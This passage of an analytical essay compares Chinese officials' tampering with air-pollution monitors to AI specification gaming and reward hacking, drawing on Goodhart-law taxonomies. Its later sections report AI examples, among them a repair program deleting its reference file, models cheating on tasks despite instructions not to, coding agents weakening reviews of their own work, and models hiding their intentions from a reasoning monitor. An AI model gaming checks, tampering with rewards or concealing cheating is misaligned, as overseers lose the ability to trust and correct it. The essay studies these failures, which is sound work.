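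Fisman and colleagues find that, among the more polluted cities, satellite-measured PM2.5 fell by 0.56 µg/m³ less between late 2015 and late 2018 in those with a related contract than in those without one. They compare this with the 0.42 to 0.86 µg/m³ reduction from the monitoring programme reported in the published version of Axbard and Deng's study, and conclude that collusion undid 65% to 130% of the reform's benefit. That comparison is doubtful, because the range measures the effect of installing stations, not of handing them to private firms. In the 2020 version of the study, a similar range of 0.41 to 0.64 µg/m³ is the effect of one additional station, and the typical city received three.

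In 2018 the ministry also announced a satellite network to monitor PM2.5 in 28 cities in and around the Beijing region. According to China Daily's *Satellite network pinpoints sources of pollution*, the ministry divided the area into 36,793 squares of 9 square kilometres each and selected 3,600 of the more polluted ones for closer monitoring. A system like this makes cleaning up only around the stations less useful to officials, because it can detect pollution that they have moved away from a station. But it would remove the incentive to do this only if the government also used the satellite data to assess them.

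### Official readings and the US embassy's

The US embassy and consulates provided another check on the official data until mid-2017. Turiel and Kaufmann (2021), in *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China*, compared hourly PM2.5 from the American monitors in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou, Chengdu and Shenyang with the average of nearby official stations, from January 2015 to June 2017. They estimated the usual relationship between the two sets of readings and looked for hours that departed sharply from it. They did not treat a constant difference as suspicious, because the American monitors stood in city centres, where the air tends to be dirtier.

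Turiel and Kaufmann found 1,390 hours, out of 101,245, in which the gap between the official and American readings was unusual. Chance alone would have produced about 1,012. In 68% of the unusual hours, the official figure was too low relative to the American one. Shanghai was the exception. It had no more unusual hours than chance would produce, and its official figure was too high about as often as too low. Unusually low official figures were more common when the American monitors recorded heavy pollution. In the most polluted of these hours, the official readings were between 18% and 41% below the American ones, depending on the city.

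Turiel and Kaufmann tested the method on five pairs of neighbouring stations in Taiwan, where they had no reason to suspect fraud, and found no significant excess of unusual hours. They also applied it to the known cases in Xinyu and Xinyang, where each affected station diverged from its neighbours in the two months when the ministry said the interference took place. Each had also diverged in some earlier periods, which could mean that the tampering began before the ministry noticed or that the method sometimes raises false alarms.

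The link with heavy pollution is weaker evidence than it seems. When the American monitor happens to read high, it is also likely to read high relative to the official stations, even if nobody has interfered with them. The same link appeared in Shanghai, where there was no other sign of misreporting. The excess of unusual hours in the other four cities is more convincing, though the effect on average reported pollution was tiny. The unusual hours made up 1.4% of the total and differed from the expected value by 12.9 µg/m³ on average, after allowing for those in the opposite direction, which comes to less than 0.2 µg/m³ over the whole period. However, the method cannot detect an official station that always reads too low by the same amount, since this would become part of the usual relationship.

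### How much the air improved

China's air did become much cleaner. According to a University of Chicago estimate in the slides from Development Asia, pollution fell about 40% between 2013 and 2020. The United States took from 1970 to 1994 to achieve the same reduction. Official PM2.5 averages for urban areas fell more, by 54%, from 72 to 33 µg/m³. Part of the difference may be because the official network grew. The smaller cities that joined in 2015 had somewhat cleaner air than the national average, so adding them would lower the official figure even if no city's air had changed.

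The distortions researchers have measured since automation are too small to explain most of this 40% fall. Local clean-up lowered pollution near stations by about 3% relative to other areas, and readings fell by 3% to 6% after related contracts, in a minority of cities. Turiel and Kaufmann accept that independent data confirm the improvement, although they think misreporting may have exaggerated it. Official figures may instead understate the improvement in comparisons that start before 2013, because cities were then underreporting PM10, as the 35% jump at automation showed.

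There is more reason to doubt the official trend between 2016 and 2018. Fisman and colleagues compared the worst PM2.5 value in each city and month as measured by stations and as estimated from satellite data. The satellite values dropped in late 2015 and then stayed roughly level, while the station readings continued to fall. This comparison covers the worst pollution, not the annual average, and local clean-up could explain some of the gap. Satellite estimates of PM2.5 are also not always fully independent, because researchers often calibrate them with readings from the ground. Fisman and colleagues therefore used optical depth, which does not have this problem, as a further check.

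Even a real fall in PM2.5 can overstate how much the air has improved. In *The Unseen Costs of Blue Skies*, Graff Zivin, Li and colleagues studied the introduction of the national monitoring network and found that PM2.5 fell significantly while ozone rose sharply. They argue that local governments facing strict PM2.5 targets cut the emissions that form particles and neglected those that form ozone. The policy reduced deaths from PM2.5, but they conclude that the increase in ozone did serious harm.

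## Goodhart's law, specification gaming and whether AI researchers cite the cases

### Four ways a proxy can fail

Putting cotton in a sampler, spraying water around a station and increasing enforcement in the streets nearby can all improve the reading by more than they improve the city's air, but they do so in different ways. Researchers concerned with AI have developed terms for such differences. Scott Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a classification in December 2017 and expanded it with David Manheim the next year. They imagine a "regulator" who cares about a goal but can act only on a metric, and they sort the possible failures into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial types.

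Regressional failure affects every inexact metric, even when nobody cheats. Suppose each city's reading is its true pollution plus a random error. The city with the lowest reading is probably clean, but the error has probably also lowered its reading. If both quantities are normally distributed and error accounts for a quarter of the variation between cities' readings, a city that reads 40 µg/m³ below the average is, on average, only about 30 below it.

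In an extremal failure, pressure on the metric pushes it into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what its makers designed it for. A causal failure happens when the regulator's intervention breaks the link between metric and goal, for instance by changing the metric directly. In an adversarial failure, somebody with different goals breaks the link. If the regulator's incentives gave that person the motive, Manheim and Garrabrant call the result a cobra effect, after a story in which British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

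*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to Garrabrant's original post, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category. The Chinese cases support this. Blocking monitors with cotton, spraying water near them and cleaning up the surrounding area are all adversarial, and specifically cobra effects, because the central government's assessments gave officials a reason to want low readings. Calling them all adversarial doesn't distinguish a crime from a partly successful environmental policy. But Manheim and Garrabrant also note that a cobra effect can take any of the causal forms, and those forms do distinguish the tactics.

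### Where each tactic breaks the link

Pollution across the city affects the air at a station's inlet, and the air at the inlet determines the reading. Officials can intervene at any point in this chain.

In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of a "normal cobra effect", the agent changes a cause of the metric that the regulator had ignored because it never varied. Here that cause is obstruction of the monitor's inlet. When the ministry designed the network, it could assume that nothing blocked the inlets. Officials in Xi'an blocked them with cotton, which changed the readings without making the air cleaner.

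Spraying acts one step earlier, on the air around the inlet, so the monitor accurately measures unrepresentative air. Manheim and Garrabrant call this an intervention on an intermediary. In their simple model, the intervention fixes the intermediary at a set value, after which the metric carries no information about the goal. A mist cannon is less drastic. If it always removed a fifth of the PM10 near the inlet, the reading would still rise and fall with the city's air, but at four-fifths of the proper level. Cotton left permanently in place would have much the same effect. Such interference ruins comparisons between stations that officials have interfered with and those they have left alone, and the ministry used the readings to compare cities.

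Local clean-up reduces pollution itself, but only where it affects a reading. Manheim and Garrabrant cover this case when they describe a goal that depends on several factors, only some of which the metric reflects. People who live near a station do breathe better air. The reading is misleading because the government takes it to describe the whole city, and it is most misleading if officials have only moved the pollution elsewhere.

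Ghanem and Zhang suspected that, before automation, officials discarded data from bad hours. The taxonomy also covers this. Officials would have selected the true measurements that suited them, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a non-causal cobra effect.

They also connect adversarial failures with Campbell's law, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell. It holds that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more it will be subject to "corruption pressures" and the more it will distort the processes it is supposed to monitor. This arguably describes the Chinese experience better than Goodhart's original sentence, which predicts only that a statistical regularity will collapse. Officials corrupted the indicator by blocking monitors with cotton, and they distorted the process by concentrating enforcement around stations, even where every reading was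 accurate.

### Gaming a reward and tampering with it

AI researchers make a similar distinction between gaming a reward and tampering with it. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, which its designers choose as a proxy for what they want. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post for the AI company DeepMind, defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of its examples, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by turning the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

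The arm did not interfere with the measurement of height. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent acting in the real world might alter its specification, because every specification exists physically somewhere, for example as a reward function stored on a computer. They call this the reward tampering problem. Designers commonly assume that agents cannot do this, which is true in a sealed simulation.

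By this standard, local clean-up is gaming, because it satisfies the stated objective, a low reading from a working instrument, without producing a clean city. Blocking the inlet with cotton is tampering, because it corrupts a sensor on which the reward depends. Spraying is harder to classify. Its nearest AI counterpart is a simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that the human evaluator thought it had succeeded. The camera worked properly but showed a misleading view. Krakovna and colleagues treat this as a problem of inaccurate human feedback, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) puts "camera-angle hacks" in the same class as rewriting tests and tampering with rewards. China's environment ministry similarly banned covering, blocking and spraying an inlet in a single clause.

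Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, argue that the distinction between tampering and gaming is "somewhat imprecise". A reward function assigns a number to each state of the world, and in principle the description of that state could include the effects of tampering. Suppose the ministry scored a city on its reading and also on whether the inlet was clear. Blocking the inlet would then be a low-scoring action. Switching to a mist cannon would exploit a gap in the scoring rule, which is gaming. So whether an act counts as tampering depends partly on how much of the world the reward function takes into account. Skalse and colleagues therefore treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking.

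Their own definition ignores the method and looks only at rankings. Two reward functions are "hackable" if there are two courses of action, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ and J₂ are the expected totals of the true reward and the proxy. Let π be stuffing cotton into the sampler and π′ a modest cut in a factory's emissions. The city's residents are better off with π′, but if the cotton lowers the reading further, π scores higher on the proxy. Comparing the cotton with doing nothing would not meet the definition, because the air is equally dirty in both cases and the policy that scores higher on the proxy must have a strictly lower true reward.

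One of their examples closely resembles local clean-up. A robot has three equally important rooms to clean. If its owner rewards it only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic earns more than cleaning the other two rooms. If the owner rewards it for two of the rooms, cleaning fewer rooms never earns more than cleaning more of them.

The same reasoning applies to a city made up of equally important neighbourhoods. If at least two of them have no station, cleaning both does more good than cleaning one that has a station, yet only the latter improves the reading. The proxy is safe only if at most one neighbourhood lacks a station, and no real city comes near that. More stations still make the conflict less severe, which fits Axbard and Deng's finding that pollution fell most in cities assigned the most stations. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition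 is deliberately strict. It shows that a proxy could reward the wrong choice, but doesn't measure how often anyone will make that choice or how much harm will follow.

### A "Goodhart regime" and a "Campbell regime"

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) divides the cases by what happens to the evaluation. It adapts a 1991 economic model in which a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. In the adapted model, an agent divides limited effort among many aspects of quality. Each aspect i has a true importance wᵢ, and those that the evaluation covers also earn a reward rᵢ. The agent behaves as if a measured aspect had the weight λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ and an unmeasured one only (1 − λ)wᵢ, where λ is the degree to which the evaluation, rather than the real goal, drives its behaviour. Wang and Huang prove that such an agent puts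 too little effort into the unmeasured aspects.

To apply this to a city, suppose that air near the stations and air elsewhere each have a weight of 1, that the reward for air near the stations is also 1, and that λ is ½. Officials then act as if air elsewhere had a weight of only ½. If the benefit of cleaning grows with the square root of effort, they will put four times as much effort into the areas near stations, although an even split would be best. Under the model, officials also neglect something the evaluation covers if the reward for it is smaller than its importance. That would fit the rise in ozone, which the index included but the strict targets did not.

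In what Wang and Huang call the Goodhart regime, the agent takes the evaluation as given and shifts its effort towards whatever it measures. In the Campbell regime, the agent also works to degrade the evaluation. Wider evaluation helps in the Goodhart regime but may be self-defeating in the Campbell regime, if the agent can degrade the evaluation faster than the regulator can improve it. Wang and Huang conjecture, but have not proved, that agents move from the Goodhart regime to the Campbell regime once they become capable enough.

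Local clean-up belongs to the Goodhart regime. The paper's detailed definition of the Campbell regime covers agents that produce outputs which are harder to assess accurately, and excludes those that modify the evaluator's code. Spraying the air around a monitor arguably fits this definition better than blocking the monitor with cotton, because spraying leaves the instrument alone and makes the air it samples less informative, whereas cotton is closer to modifying the evaluator. Cotton seems to fit the broader description in the paper's abstract, "actively degrading the evaluation system itself".

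The Chinese history doesn't follow the conjectured sequence either. Officials altered data first, and local clean-up increased after automation made this difficult. If wealth is a rough guide to a city's capability, the conjecture also suggests that richer cities should have manipulated more, but the automation study found larger understatements in poorer ones. Part of the conjecture does fit, because Wang and Huang place the threshold where the benefit of manipulation equals its cost, and automation made manipulation harder. In China that difficulty seems to have mattered more than officials' capability.

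### What AI researchers cite instead

A limited search found no AI text that cites the Chinese cases. The most likely place would be Victoria Krakovna's list of specification gaming examples, which many papers on the subject use as a source. An April 2024 copy of the list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, contains only AI and simulated systems. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the post that introduced the list, describes it as a collection of unintended behaviours in AI systems, so the Chinese cases fall outside its purpose.

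Some entries nonetheless closely resemble the Chinese tactics. GenProg, which repairs faulty software, was scored by comparing the repaired program's output with the correct output stored in a file. It deleted the file and made the program output nothing, so that the two matched. A robot vacuum cleaner trained to go fast without hitting its bumper sensors learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers at the back, which is much like a city moving its pollution away from the monitors.

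Texts that include human examples use cases other than the Chinese monitors. Krakovna and colleagues mention King Midas and a student who copies homework. Manheim and Garrabrant use cobras and a teacher who changes grades, while Skalse and colleagues cite universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants in order to look selective. *Goodhart's Law*, Bloom and Nesov's entry on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, describes a Soviet factory that was judged on the number of shoes it produced and so made tiny ones. The November 2026 version on the related site LessWrong has the same story. The EA Forum's entry imagines a university that promotes researchers for the number of papers they publish. The example closest to the Xi'an case is Steele's rain gauge that somebody fills by hand.

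Outside AI safety, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) discuss such failures in fields from economics to ecology in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*. In the abstract, they give the example of teachers who teach to the test, and ask whether the failures in different fields are only superficially similar or share a mechanism.

The search did not cover AI texts in Chinese or the specialised research on measurement tampering, where a reference to blocked air samplers would be most natural. A citation may well exist there. One reason for the apparent lack of citations may be that different researchers study the behaviour of algorithms and failures that also involve people. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) observes that "reward hacking" usually refers to an algorithm's own behaviour, and distinguishes it from failures that involve both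 people and algorithms.

The omission matters because the usual human examples are poorly documented or invented. Manheim and Garrabrant call the cobra story "supposed", and Bloom and Nesov present the shoe factory as a "Soviet story". A court judgment documents the Xi'an case, with names, dates and hourly readings from the blocked station and nearby stations.

### How far the analogy goes

The cases are well documented, but that doesn't make them good analogies. The most obvious difficulty is that blocking a monitor's inlet with cotton was plain fraud. Specification gaming means satisfying the letter of an objective, whereas the officials broke a ministry rule that expressly banned blocking an inlet and hoped that nobody would notice.

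This is a sound objection to calling the use of cotton specification gaming in the narrow sense, though not to calling it tampering. It also assumes that an AI system faces only one specification. In practice an AI agent may work under an instruction that forbids cheating and a score that rewards it, roughly as the officials did. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026), a report for MIRI, reproduces results that the evaluation group METR published in 2025. A model cheated in 80% of attempts, both with the original prompt and when the prompt also said "Please do not cheat". It cheated in 95% when the prompt asked it to use only methods the task's designer probably intended. Rogero also reports that AI coding agents have weakened the monitoring or review of their own work during ordinary use.

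Another objection is that the readings never became worthless. The old index followed satellite measurements closely even while officials were manipulating it, and the later fall in pollution was largely real. Under a strict interpretation, Goodhart's law might not apply at all. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses "Goodharting" only where pursuing a proxy first improves the real outcome and then, past some threshold, makes it worse. China's particle pollution shows no such turn, so the officials' gaming of their reward doesn't count as Goodharting under this definition.

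*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) expresses the difference in degree by modelling a metric as the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, the law holds only in a very weak form. If very large discrepancies are common enough, the law can take a strong form, in which better scores go with worse outcomes among the highest scores. China's annual averages look like the weak form. But on the evening the Xi'an court used as its example, the blocked station scored far better than its neighbours and probably had some of the dirtiest air.

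False readings were also harmful partly because the readings kept enough value for people to believe and rely on them. Greenstone and colleagues found that online searches for face masks and air filters rose when monitoring became automatic. Publicity about the new stations may explain some of the increase, but the increase suggests that residents had been taking fewer precautions than they would have with accurate figures.

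The officials also had careers to protect, hid what they were doing and knew they could be punished, unlike a boat in a video game that circles endlessly to collect points. Rogero notes that simple systems hit upon such behaviour more or less by accident, and that training reinforced it because it scored well. The usual reply is that the theory does not need motives. Wang and Huang assume only that an agent behaves as if it were maximising something, the same assumption economists make about people. This is enough to predict where an agent will direct its effort, but it leaves out concealment, which determined how long the tampering in Xi'an and Linfen lasted.

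Recent AI systems have narrowed this gap. Rogero cites a benchmark in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's written reasoning, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. He also cites evidence that when developers train models using a monitor of that reasoning, the models can learn to hide their intentions while continuing to cheat. An official who expects prison may decide not to tamper, or may put on a mask and a helmet first, as the participants in Linfen did. Penalties in training may also teach models to conceal cheating, but a developer, unlike a court, can retrain the offender and repeat the test.
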